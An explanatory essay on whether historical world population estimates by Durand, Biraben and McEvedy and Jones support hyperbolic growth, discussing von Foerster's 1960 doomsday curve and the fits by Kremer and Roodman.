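# Durand's and Biraben's historical world population estimates as a test of hyperbolic growth

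## What is hyperbolic growth, and why does testing it need ancient population figures?

In the 1970s, the demographers John Durand and Jean-Noël Biraben each published estimates of world population going back to antiquity. Durand worked at the University of Pennsylvania and Biraben at INED, the French national institute for demographic studies. Economists use such estimates to test the claim that the human population, and the economy with it, grew faster the larger it became. A population that kept growing this way would reach infinity at a finite date. The best-known tests of the claim rely mainly on a third series, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in their *Atlas of World Population History* in 1978. Durand's and Biraben's estimates matter most as a check on that series.

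### The growth equation

Write y for the size of whatever is growing, people or output, and t for time in years. The claim is then that

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where s is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. The scale exponent B measures how strongly growth depends on size, since each doubling of y multiplies the growth rate by 2^B. The notation comes from Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

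If B = 0, the growth rate does not depend on size. Growth is exponential, every doubling takes the same time, and y never becomes infinite. Roodman points out that exponential growth requires no contact between the parts of a population. If a country consists of two towns that each grow by 1 percent a year, the country also grows by 1 percent a year. With any other B, the parts must affect one another, for instance by copying each other's inventions, which pushes B above 0, or by competing for the same land, which pushes B below 0.

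For B other than 0 the solution, starting from size y0, is

y = (y0^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

When B is above 0, the bracket shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero and y becomes infinite. This finite-time singularity arrives y0^(−B)/(s·B) years after the start, which equals 1 divided by the product of B and the starting growth rate.

When B = 1, growth is hyperbolic. The growth rate is proportional to size, y, and the number of years left before the singularity is 1 divided by the growth rate. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls this inverse the "growth time", which is 300 years when the singularity is 300 years away and 200 years when it is 200 years away. He also recommends plotting 1/y against time. Under hyperbolic growth, 1/y falls to zero along a straight line, so the plot makes it easy to see where the data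 depart from that line.

Suppose B = 1 and the first doubling takes 1,000 years. The population is now twice as large, so its percentage growth rate is twice as high and the next doubling takes 500 years, then 250, then 125. These times never add up to more than 2,000 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period. With B between 0 and 1, growth is still superexponential and reaches infinity in a finite time, but each doubling shortens the next one by less.

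| B | First three doublings (years) | Years until infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | never |
| 0.5 | 1,000, 707, 500 | 3,414 |
| 1 | 1,000, 500, 250 | 2,000 |

### Why count people, and why go so far back

There is little direct evidence of world output before about 1800, so researchers use population instead. They justify this with an idea from the English economist Thomas Malthus (1766–1834), who argued that land and technology determine how much food there is, and that population stays near the number that the food can support. Suppose a better plough raises the harvest by a tenth. For a while everyone eats better, more children survive and the population grows. But the amount of land stays the same, so each additional worker adds less food than the last, and food per person falls back until births and deaths balance again, with the extra output now supporting a larger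 population.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, writes this Malthusian assumption as a rule. Population rises whenever income per head is above some fixed level and falls whenever it is below. If income per head always returns to that level, total output equals the level times the number of people, and output and population grow at the same rate. (Kremer adds that more people means more inventors, which is how he arrives at B = 1.)

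The rule can only hold as an average over long periods. After a plague, the survivors have more land each, and for some generations the population is smaller than the economy could support. From about 1800 the rule stops holding altogether, because income per head in the industrialising countries kept rising and richer families eventually had fewer children.

Population can therefore stand in for output only in the older centuries. Old figures are also useful for a statistical reason. B can be estimated only from how the growth rate changes with size, and size has to change a great deal before the effect can be distinguished from noise. In the example with B = 1, growth starts at 0.05 percent a year and reaches 0.053 percent a century later, too small a change to distinguish from exponential growth in any historical record. In the McEvedy and Jones series, as Kremer tabulates it, population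 rose from 170 million in AD 1 to 900 million in 1800, a little over two doublings. Starting from 10,000 BC, with 4 million people, gives nearly eight. A series that began in 1700 would contain one great acceleration, the Industrial Revolution, which a single jump in the growth rate would explain about as well as a smooth law does.

### The curve of 1960

The most famous fit of a hyperbolic curve is in *Doomsday*, by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960). Biologists usually expect crowding to slow growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle, but the paper suggested that more people might mean faster growth. Its reasoning was that creatures that can communicate form coalitions, and a large enough coalition acts like a single player in a game against nature. The paper's model therefore let the growth rate rise with a power of population.

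To test this they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, out of encyclopaedias, almanacs and United Nations and League of Nations publications. They threw out any that seemed to be copies of one another and left the 1958 figure out of the calculation. Least squares then gave them

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t the year. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a B of about 1.01, so the fitted curve is very nearly hyperbolic, although an exponent of exactly 1 falls just outside the stated error of 0.009. The date of infinity was 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The decimal lands in the middle of November, and the thirteenth was a Friday and von Foerster's birthday. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

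It is not entirely clear how they did the calculation. Roodman doubts that anyone could easily have fitted all three numbers at once in the age of the slide rule. He suspects that they chose the date somewhat informally and then fitted a straight line in logarithms. If he is right, the error they printed for the exponent, less than 1 percent, is too small because it leaves out the uncertainty in the date.

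The curve seems weakest at its ancient end. The formula gives 95 million people for AD 1 and 187 million for AD 1000. In the US Census Bureau's table of published estimates, the figures range from 170 to 400 million for AD 1 and from 254 to 345 million for AD 1000. The curve is below the lowest estimate at both dates, by almost half at AD 1.

Von Foerster and colleagues reported a root mean square deviation of only about 7 percent between their 24 points and the curve, so no single point can be off by more than about a third (0.07 × √24 is 0.34). Their total for the time of Christ must therefore have been below roughly 145 million, lower than any figure in the Census Bureau table. Because their curve starts so low, population on it nearly doubles between AD 1 and AD 1000, compared with a 56 percent rise in the McEvedy and Jones series.

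They also remarked that Charlemagne, with the evidence available to him, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. This is weaker evidence of a stable fit than it sounds, because Charlemagne had no figures for world population and the totals for his time are modern reconstructions.

### What happened by November 2026

The 1960 formula's date for infinite population has passed. StatisticsTimes' *World population*, which reproduces the United Nations projections, gives a population of 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026 and growth of 0.83 percent for the year. The formula gives more than 470 billion for the same day. The date's margin of 5.5 years extends to 2032, but on a curve that reaches infinity in that year, population would already be growing by about 17 percent a year.

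The growth rate stopped following the hyperbolic curve about fifty years ago. In the table below, the observed rates up to the 1980s are from Kremer, the rate for 2000 is from United Nations data cited in DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, and the last is from StatisticsTimes. The right-hand column is calculated from the 1960 formula.

| Period | Observed growth (% a year) | Growth on the 1960 curve (% a year) |
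|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 1.82 | 1.38 |
| 1960s | 2.02 | 1.60 |
| 1970s | 1.86 | 1.91 |
| 1980s | 1.81 | 2.38 |
| 2000 | about 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 2026 | 0.83 | about 270 |

The population growth rate was well above the curve's in the 1950s and 1960s, peaked in 1963 and fell below the curve's in the 1970s. The total population stayed above the curve for longer because of the earlier rapid growth. It was 5.33 billion in 1990, against 5.03 billion on the curve, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still found it above the curve in 1994. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports that the divergence became evident from the late 1970s, while the historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, says the equation lost its accuracy around 1993. The two dates probably differ because the earlier one fits the growth rate and the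 later one fits the total.

Demographers had expected the forecast to fail much sooner. Harold Dorn, a public health expert, wrote in 1962 that it would set a record for "the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", according to a *Science* news report excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). Instead, the curve underestimated the world's population for three decades.

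The same exercise works for output, at least in hindsight. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits world output from AD 1 to 1973 with a "quadratic-hyperbolic" curve (B = 0.5 in the notation above), which reaches infinity on 23 July 2005. The paper suggests, half in jest, that von Foerster and colleagues could have announced that date if they had had the output figures, which came out only in 2001.

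Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that its forecast date was tongue-in-cheek, meant to show how hopeless it is to project a fixed law on to a system that can regulate itself. The paper's text supports this reading. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as before, and its last pages call for a "peoplo-stat" that would hold families to a little over two children. Cohen complained to Gibbs that von Foerster made no allowance for people choosing smaller families, which is a fair criticism of the equation but less fair of the paper as a whole. Something like the proposed control on family size did later develop, largely through parents' own choices.

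A more serious criticism is that the curve describes a short and unusual period. The economist Javier Birchenall, in a comment in *Science* that Slashdot quotes, draws from it a warning about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". Yakovenko's refit gives that some numbers. On his plot of 1/N the points from about 1800 to 2000 do lie close to a straight line, heading for zero in 2030, and after 2000 they bend away from it. (He expects a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The United Nations total is already higher, though he fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly lower.)

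Before 1700 he needs a different, slower curve, in which the growth rate is a constant plus a term proportional to population. The constant dominates while the population is small, so early growth is nearly exponential, with a growth time of 2,800 years. The two terms become equal only at 390 million people, and the curve, if continued, would not reach infinity until the year 3130. The two curves cross in 1693, when the yearly increase in population roughly quadruples.

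That looks more like a change in the pattern of growth than a single law holding from antiquity to the present, and Yakovenko attributes it to industry and fossil fuels. But all his totals before 1800 come from HYDE, a Dutch reconstruction of past population and land use. Another series with higher or lower numbers for the ancient and medieval world would shift the slower curve and change the size of the break.

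## How did Durand and Biraben make their estimates, and how uncertain are they?

Nobody counted the whole world's population before the twentieth century. In *How many people on earth?*, Federico and Tena-Junguito (2023) rebuilt the world totals for 1800 to 1938 country by country. They report that only 24 sovereign countries held a census between 1855 and 1864. They could not find enough sources to go back before 1800, and they call most of their figures for the early nineteenth century "highly conjectural". Anyone estimating a total for AD 1 therefore has to start from the few counts that survive, such as those from Rome and China, guess the populations of the regions that left none, and add everything up.

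### Durand's review of other people's figures

Durand set out to evaluate earlier estimates, not to produce a new series, and he described both his 1974 working paper and the 1977 article that followed it as evaluations. In the working paper, *Historical Estimates of World Population*, he complained of demographers' "predilection for precise measures" and welcomed the growing interest in periods for which exact data are scarce. In the article, he tabulated earlier estimates and graded the evidence behind them from A to D. A D meant that the number came from an assumed growth rate, without any data on that place and time.

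Newberry reports in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* that Durand gave a D to most of the figures from Colin Clark, an economist whose 1967 book gave world totals from AD 14 onwards. None of Clark's figures from before 1750 got better than a C, except those for China.

A grade describes only the evidence behind a figure, so a D figure may be close to the truth by luck, but it is still useless for testing a law of growth. If an author starts from a region's known population in 1750 and works back to AD 1000 by assuming growth of 0.05 percent a year, anyone who later measures the growth between those dates will find the assumed 0.05 percent.

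Durand gave a range for world population at each date, such as 270 to 330 million for AD 1. When several published figures have equally good or equally poor support, a single number would hide the fact that the evidence doesn't favor any one of them. His ranges narrow towards the present, from about 10 percent either side of the midpoint at AD 1 to less than 2 percent in 1900.

### Biraben's curves

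Biraben, who published his estimates in French in 1979 and in English in 1980, calculated new totals from existing data. In a passage that Newberry quotes, he explained that he had "neither the means nor the time" to search all the documents for new data, so he collated the published figures for each country. He then considered the country's economic, political and medical history, drew a curve through the figures, and extended it into the past.

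The evidence behind such a curve varies by date. Where a country has several published figures, the curve has to pass near them. Between those figures, its shape depends on how Biraben thought a war or an epidemic had affected the population. Before the earliest figure, its shape depends entirely on his judgment.

The method allows population to fall. Biraben's world total drops from 256 million in AD 200 to 206 million in AD 400, and from 443 million in 1340 to 374 million in 1400, after the Black Death. McEvedy and Jones have 190 million at both of the earlier dates, and a decline of only 10 million between 1300 and 1400. Biraben wrote that most authors evade the uncertainties of ancient times by assuming more or less regular exponential growth. The Yale economic historian Timothy Guinnane translates this remark in a footnote to *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*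 (2021).

Newberry ranks Biraben's series below that of McEvedy and Jones, partly because Biraben was so open about its limits and partly because the economic historian Angus Maddison found theirs more detailed and better documented. The first reason seems weak, since McEvedy and Jones were just as open. "We haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky," they wrote. "Well, not often."

### McEvedy and Jones's method

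McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for the general public. The 1978 atlas has a population graph for each country or region, mostly within modern borders, with figures every 50 or 100 years. It lists references for each group of estimates but seldom explains how the authors used them, so Guinnane had to work out much of the method from the figures.

McEvedy and Jones started from the earliest census and worked backwards where they could. This can work if records of births, deaths and migration survive, as they partly do for England, but most countries have no such records. For Burma, the atlas mentions a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet its figures go back to 400 BC.

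In such cases they often based a country's figures on a neighbour's. They put Afghanistan's population at exactly half of Iran's at every date before 1900, and they gave about 35 percent of countries the same growth between AD 1 and AD 1000. Elsewhere they asked how many people an economy of a given type could support. They say they based their figures for Poland before the fourteenth century on general ideas about likely population densities.

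They also defended their figure for AD 1, which is about 100 million below the one for AD 1000, by saying that it fits better on the "exponentially rising curve that everyone agrees best describes mankind's population growth". This is a serious problem for anyone using the series to test laws of growth, because one of its most important points is partly based on a belief about how population grew. It is harder to say in which direction this biases the test. Guinnane takes "exponentially" to mean growth at a constant rate, which would favour B = 0, but people also use the word loosely for any curve that keeps getting steeper.

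### The Census Bureau's table

The U.S. Census Bureau lists all three series beside several others. These are its figures for five dates, in millions:

| Year | Biraben | Durand | McEvedy and Jones | Bureau's "lower" and "upper" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 255 | 270–330 | 170 | 170–400 |
| 1000 | 254 | 275–345 | 265 | 254–345 |
| 1500 | 460 | 440–540 | 425 | 425–540 |
| 1750 | 770 | 735–805 | 720 | 629–961 |
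| 1900 | 1,633 | 1,650–1,710 | 1,625 | 1,550–1,762 |

The "lower" and "upper" figures are the lowest and highest estimates that anyone in the table published for that year, so they are not a confidence interval. For AD 1, the lower figure is McEvedy and Jones's estimate and the upper comes from a 1973 United Nations volume. For 1750, both figures come from that volume's own range. The width of the range therefore depends on how many authors covered a date and how cautious they were.

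This has an odd effect in the oldest rows. For 400 BC the table contains only Biraben's 162 million, and for the five dates from 4000 to 500 BC only McEvedy and Jones's figures, so the gap between lower and upper disappears where the evidence is thinnest. Durand's column begins at AD 1 and Biraben's at 400 BC, which means that neither can serve as a check on the Bronze Age. (Both did offer figures for about 8,000 years ago, roughly six million in Biraben's case and five to ten million in Durand's. Scholars usually reach such numbers by estimating which parts of the Earth people occupied and applying the population densities of modern hunter-gatherers.)

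Durand's ranges are narrow. McEvedy and Jones's estimates fall below his range at all five dates above, and Biraben's estimates fall below it at three.

Biraben and McEvedy and Jones both give a total for 22 dates. From AD 400 onwards they never differ by more than 20 percent. The gap exceeds 30 percent at only three dates, but these are the three earliest they have in common:

- In 200 BC Biraben has 231 million and McEvedy and Jones 150 million, a difference of 54 percent.
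- In AD 1 the difference is 50 percent.
- In AD 200 it is 35 percent, with 256 million against 190 million.

The two series rarely disagree by more than 30 percent, but this is not very reassuring, because the large disagreements come in antiquity and affect estimates of growth over the following thousand years. McEvedy and Jones estimate that the world gained 95 million people in that period, while Biraben estimates that it lost one million.

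### Why agreement between the series is weak evidence

These authors did not work separately, so the similarity of their totals gives us less reason to trust the totals than similar results from separate work would.

In *Historical Population Estimates*, Caldwell and Schindlmayr trace the consensus on world population after 1650 largely to the American demographer Walter Willcox. Alexander Carr-Saunders and Durand himself supported and modified Willcox's figures, and United Nations publications then endorsed them. Caldwell and Schindlmayr suspect that Willcox accepted poorly founded numbers too readily because he wanted to show that European expansion had made population grow in the seventeenth century.

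The effect is visible in the totals for 1800 that Federico and Tena-Junguito collected. Willcox's 1940 figure was 919 million. Five other estimates published between 1936 and 1978, including McEvedy and Jones's, lie between 890 and 919 million. Biraben's estimate is higher, at 954 million, and several later databases give even higher totals.

Willcox (1931), in *Increase in the Population of the Earth and Its Continents since 1650*, called his conclusions "provisional and temporary", and his estimate for China illustrates why. Chinese officials counted households in 1910 and began to report persons a year later, but the revolution interrupted them. Willcox therefore had to choose an average household size. An average of 4.3 gave China a population of 294 million, and 5.0, which he chose, gave 342 million. Several other compilers were using about 440 million. Replacing their figure with his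 lowered the world total by nearly 6 percent.

He thought the higher Chinese totals still contained an exaggeration from the eighteenth century. In 1774 the emperor remarked that the reported population was hardly changing and asked for more careful returns. The next year's returns were about 44 million higher.

The borrowing is, if anything, worse before 1650. Newberry describes authors slightly changing estimates that were themselves slight changes to earlier ones, and concludes that very few of the series, if any, are independent. McEvedy and Jones relied heavily on J. C. Russell's work from 1948 and also drew on Clark and Durand. Maddison then took most of his figures before 1500 from McEvedy and Jones, while the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci took his early ones from Biraben. HYDE, the Dutch database behind Yakovenko's early totals, uses McEvedy and Jones, Maddison and Livi-Bacci, so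 it mixes the two series one would most like to compare.

McEvedy and Jones refer to "the agreed figure for AD 1000". Their total for that year is within 5 percent of Biraben's, which may reflect a shared convention more than shared knowledge. Guinnane notes that, by McEvedy and Jones's own account, their world totals are close to earlier ones largely because of how they constructed them. Several economists have nevertheless cited the Census Bureau's table as if it endorsed the atlas. The Bureau says only that the totals are not very different from other people's, and it lists no country figures.

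Disagreement between estimates can be more informative here than agreement, because it shows that one was not simply copied from the other. The gap between Biraben's 255 million people and McEvedy and Jones's 170 million gives some idea of how uncertain the evidence is. The true uncertainty could be larger, since both estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

### Which objections reach the world total

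Guinnane mainly criticizes the use of McEvedy and Jones's country figures in regressions, and some of his objections hardly affect the sum of those figures.

Rounding is the clearest example of an error that matters more for individual countries than for the world total. McEvedy and Jones rounded populations below one million to the nearest 100,000, those between one and ten million to the nearest 250,000, and so on up to the nearest 5 million for populations above 100 million. In their atlas, Portugal grows from 900,000 people in 1400 to 1.25 million in 1500, a rise of 39 percent, but the unrounded figures could imply as little as 19 percent. This is a problem for studies that compare countries, particularly because rounding errors grow with population, which violates the usual statistical assumption that errors are unrelated to size. In a world total, country errors go in both directions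 and mostly cancel. Rounding a total of 170 million to the nearest 5 million adds an error of at most 1.5 percent.

Economists have split the atlas's 12 African regions into about 50 present-day countries, giving each the growth rate of its region. This adds data points but no information, and it doesn't affect the world total because the continent's population stays the same. Outdated figures for small countries also have little effect on the total. For example, the atlas shows the population of England and Wales rising in the second half of the seventeenth century, when parish registers suggest it stagnated, but only about one in a hundred of the world's people lived there.

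Errors that many countries share, however, add up. If McEvedy and Jones overestimated growth in a whole group of neighbouring countries, the world total includes the full error. The same is true of an error about China or India, however carefully they estimated the other populations.

Africa has both problems. Caldwell and Schindlmayr consider the estimates of its population before the twentieth century the most suspect part of the consensus. Working backwards requires a sound starting point, and the colonial censuses do not provide one. Federico and Tena-Junguito compared 42 of them with later scholars' estimates for the same places and years, and found that 24 were more than 10 percent too low. Almost all of those censuses date from the 1920s and 1930s, so estimating the population in AD 1 from them means extrapolating back nineteen centuries.

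The broadest objection concerns populations inferred from the economy. If McEvedy and Jones decided how many people lived in a place by imagining what its economy could feed, their figure adds no independent information about that economy and is a poor proxy for its output. Guinnane calls the use of such figures as economic proxies "partially tautological". Adding up countries does not remove the circularity. Biraben's estimates have some of the same circularity because he looked at each country's economic history before drawing his curve, though he also had published figures to guide it.

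### HYDE's error bands

The compilers of HYDE have attached explicit margins to their totals. Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*, give these for version 3.2 of the database:

| Year | Margin either side of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 5% |
| 1800 | 10% |
| 1700 | 25% |
| AD 1 | 75% |
| 10,000 BC | about 100% |

(For 10,000 BC the main text has 95 percent, but the range in the abstract, from under 10,000 people to 8.9 million around an estimate of 4.4 million, amounts to 100.)

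The HYDE estimate for AD 1 is 232 million, 36 percent higher than McEvedy and Jones's. Yet Newberry, who prefers HYDE to the other series, describes it as essentially identical to theirs apart from its modern figures and some local additions. With the margin of 75 percent, the population could be anywhere from 58 to 406 million, a sevenfold range that includes every figure for AD 1 in the Census Bureau's table.

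Klein Goldewijk and colleagues set the margins partly from the spread of published estimates and partly by their own judgement, and they meant to be cautious. The lowest estimate they found for AD 1 was 27 percent below theirs and the highest was 42 percent above. They set their margins well beyond both, which seems sensible given how much the estimators had copied from one another.

They attach no probability to the bands, saying only that values outside them are "very unlikely". Anyone using the bands in a statistical fit must therefore choose a probability for them. Treating the 75 percent margin for AD 1 as two standard deviations of a normal distribution gives a very wide but usable range, while treating it as one standard deviation implies a 9 percent chance that the world's population was negative.

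The margins also don't show how the errors at different dates are related, which affects the estimated growth. HYDE has 232 million people in AD 1 and 323 million in AD 1000, a rise of 39 percent. The rise would still be 39 percent if both totals should be 50 percent higher, but if only the first should be, the population fell from 348 million to 323 million.

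## What did Kremer and Roodman find when they fitted the figures?

Kremer and Roodman both found that the growth rate rises with population size, and rejected exponential growth by a wide margin. They differ on B, which measures how steeply the rate rises. Kremer put it at about 1 for population, and Roodman at about 0.56. Both used the McEvedy and Jones totals from 10,000 BC to 1400, so those figures cannot explain the difference.

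### Why growth might be proportional to population

Kremer had a theoretical reason to expect B = 1, and it takes three steps.

Technology limits population. Let A be the level of technology and p the number of people. Output is A·p^α, with α below 1 because land is fixed, so income per head is A·p^(α−1). Under the Malthusian rule, income per head returns to its fixed level, ȳ, which gives

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

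If land's share of output is one third, 1 − α is one third, and a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people.

More people make more inventions, and a new plough takes the same effort to invent whether ten people or ten million will use it. Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population, and that each invention raises the level of technology, A, by a given percentage. The growth rate of technology is then g·p, where g is research productivity per person and p is population.

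Combining the two, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so its growth rate is

g·p/(1−α)

This is hyperbolic growth, with s = g/(1−α).

The result B = 1 assumes that each invention raises A by a fixed percentage. If each invention adds a fixed amount to A instead, Kremer shows that B equals α, or about two thirds. In his general version, B = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ), where ψ measures how strongly research output rises with population and φ measures how strongly it rises with existing technology. So the theory supports superexponential growth much more firmly than it supports B = 1.

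Kremer also explained why the pattern should end. Population takes time to respond to better technology, so income per head rises slowly as technological progress speeds up. Once people are rich enough, they have fewer children, and population growth slows.

### Kremer's regression

His series runs from one million BC to 1990 and gives 37 growth rates. The totals before 10,000 BC come from the ecologist Edward Deevey, those from 10,000 BC to 1900 from McEvedy and Jones, and the later ones mainly from the United Nations. Kremer regressed the growth rate in each interval on the population at its start:

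growth (% a year) = −0.002 + 0.524 × population (billions)

The slope has a standard error of 0.026, and R², the share of the variation in growth that the line accounts for, is 0.92. Exponential growth would give a slope of zero and a positive constant. Kremer's constant is indistinguishable from zero, as it should be if the growth rate is proportional to population. The slope is almost identical to that of the 1960 doomsday curve, on which population grows by 0.525 percent a year as it passes one billion.

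The fit is much better for some periods than for others. In this table the last column comes from Kremer's equation:

| Interval starting | Population (millions) | Observed growth (% a year) | Growth on the line (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.139 | 0.024 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 | 0.087 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.249 | 0.220 |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.446 | 0.375 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.831 | 0.849 |
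| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.015 | 1.580 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.810 | 2.330 |

In the five centuries after 1000 BC, population grew nearly six times as fast as the fitted line implies. This barely lowers R², because the difference is only about a tenth of a percentage point. Of the 37 intervals, 27 start with fewer than a billion people, so the slope depends mostly on the other ten, which start in 1850 or later. Kremer reran the regression on the data after 200 BC and the slope hardly changed, at 0.537, but that test dropped the early points and kept the modern ones.

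He then estimated the exponent itself instead of assuming that it was 1. He did this twice with longer intervals counting for more, and twice with all intervals counting equally:

| | All data | Without the 1970s and 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Longer intervals count for more | 1.03 (standard error 0.081) | 1.22 (0.112) |
| All intervals count equally | 1.43 (0.122) | 0.91 (0.097) |

All four estimates are far above zero, but they are not consistently close to 1. Leaving out two decades raises B under one weighting and lowers it by a third under the other. Kremer warned that a wide range of exponents fits the data nearly equally well and that readers should take these estimates "with a grain of salt".

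### Do errors in the early figures matter?

Kremer thought errors in the earliest population figures would have little effect on his regression, because a least-squares fit depends on the absolute size of errors and early growth rates were tiny. Deevey's totals imply growth of 0.0004 percent a year between 300,000 and 25,000 BC. Even if the true rate was ten times higher, the error would be about 0.004 percentage points, probably smaller than the error for 1600 to 1650.

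His second argument was that random errors would hide the pattern rather than create it. If the estimate for some date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so a small population appears to go with rapid growth and the fitted slope is too low. He worried more that McEvedy and Jones had fitted their numbers to a theory. But as far as he could tell, they thought population jumped after great inventions and then levelled off, which would also count against his model.

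Errors in the early figures therefore cannot spoil the fit, but correct early figures cannot do much to confirm it either. Whether one law governed both antiquity and the modern world depends on proportional differences in growth rates, such as whether a population of 50 million grew at 0.14 percent a year or at 0.02 percent, and the regression treats those two rates as nearly the same. The argument about random errors also does not cover mistakes that several neighbouring dates share.

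Deevey put the population in 4000 BC at 86.5 million, about twelve times the McEvedy and Jones figure of 7 million. Kremer's regression on Deevey's series still gives a slope of 0.522, almost the same as the 0.524 from the main data.

### The check against Durand

Kremer ran the same regression on Durand's figures, using the midpoints of his ranges. The slope is 0.816, with a standard error of 0.062 and an R² of 0.98. The close fit is less impressive than it looks because there are only five observations, the intervals between AD 1, 1000, 1500, 1750, 1900 and 1975.

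(Kremer has 510 million for 1500, while the midpoint of Durand's range in the U.S. Census Bureau's table is 490 million. Using 490 changes the slope by only 0.002.)

The slope is higher than 0.524 mainly because the intervals are longer. Under Kremer's model, growth speeds up within each interval, so the population at the start is smaller than the population that produced the growth. The McEvedy and Jones totals at Durand's dates give a slope of 0.83, so the two series give nearly the same slope when the dates match. The 1975 total in this calculation, 4,079 million, comes from De Long's (1998) extension of Kremer's series in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*

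The estimates differ for the first millennium. Durand's midpoints rise by 3 percent between AD 1 and AD 1000, and the McEvedy and Jones totals rise by 56 percent. The slopes still match because the interval from 1900 to 1975 accounts for about 70 percent of the variation in population in Durand's series, and all the estimates are similar for the twentieth century. Kremer's check therefore confirms the modern acceleration but provides little evidence about the ancient one.

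Kremer also tested Clark's series, which gave 0.497 from 18 intervals. It is not independent evidence, since Durand reviewed Clark's figures among others. He did not test Biraben's series, although the Census Bureau's table includes Biraben's figures for 25 dates.

### Evidence from regions that lost contact

Part of Kremer's case hardly depends on ancient population totals. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Larger regions had room for more people, so under his model their technology should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmania had between 0.018 and 0.074, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer ranks the five regions' technology in the same order as their land area, and calculates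 that chance would produce this order one time in 120.

Kremer's model predicts the order of the regions' population densities better than the densities themselves. When Kremer set it to reproduce the density of the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimate. The regions also differed in their native crops and animals, and five cases are too few to separate the effect of those differences from the effect of size.

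### Roodman's model of random shocks

Roodman, who worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, finished his paper in June 2020. He objected to how Kremer's regression treats random events. It predicts growth over an interval from the population at the start and adds one random error for everything else. Suppose a plague kills a third of the population fifty years into a thousand-year interval. If growth depends on population size, the population will also grow more slowly for the remaining 950 years. An early invention has the opposite effect, and its benefits compound. A single error for the whole interval leaves out these later effects, and the intervals in these data range from 5,000 years to less than ten.

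He replaced the regression with an equation in which shocks arrive at every moment and feed into all later growth:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·Y^(1+B/2)·dW

Y is gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. The term with s is the growth law from the first section, δ is a constant rate of decay or growth, dW is a step in a continuous random walk, and σ scales that step. Roodman looked for the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the recorded history most probable.

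To compare the two methods, he simulated 10,000 histories with a known B of 0.552 and tried to recover it. The estimates from his method had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for the regression. But he generated those histories from his own equation, so the advantage holds only if the equation is roughly right.

Roodman (2020) explains in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a less technical account, that he preferred output to population because it better reflects the capacity to innovate. For the ancient world, the choice makes little difference to the data. He multiplied the McEvedy and Jones population totals by income per head, which he set at $400 a year in 10,000 BC, about subsistence level. Income per head reaches only $625 by 1500, while population rises more than a hundredfold. Between the few dates for which Maddison had estimated incomes, Roodman assumed that income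 moved with population, so any error in population carries over into gross world product, slightly enlarged.

His results depend somewhat on where the data start and how often he samples them after 1950:

| Series | B (standard error) | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BC, every ten years after 1950 | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 |
| GWP from 10,000 BC, every year after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 |
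| GWP from 1 million BC, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 |
| GWP from 1 million BC, every year after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 |
| Population from 10,000 BC, every ten years after 1950 | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 |

Roodman mildly prefers the first row, because the older figures are more conjectural and yearly data include short-term booms and slumps. The median year is the year by which half of the model's possible futures have reached infinity. The standard error is 8 years for the 2047 estimate and 48 years for the 2175 estimate.

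Roodman's B for population is about half of Kremer's 1.03. The change of method probably explains little of the difference, since in the simulations the regression overestimated B by only 0.02 on average. The extra three decades of data seem a more likely cause. Between 1990 and 2019 the population rose from 5.3 to 7.6 billion while its growth rate fell from about 1.8 to 1.1 percent, whereas a high B implies that the growth rate rises with population. A population fit that stopped in 1990 would settle the question, but Roodman does not report one. His estimate is still compatible with Kremer's theory, because it is within two standard errors of two thirds, the value of B that the theory implies if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology.

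### Why 2047 for output and 2175 for population?

The two values of B are nearly equal, so the gap must come from the growth rates. Without shocks, the time left before infinity is 1/(B × growth rate), as in the first section. At the size the world had reached in 2019, Roodman's fitted equations imply growth of about 7.1 percent a year for GWP and 1.2 percent for population. That leaves about 25 years for GWP and 147 for population, close to his medians.

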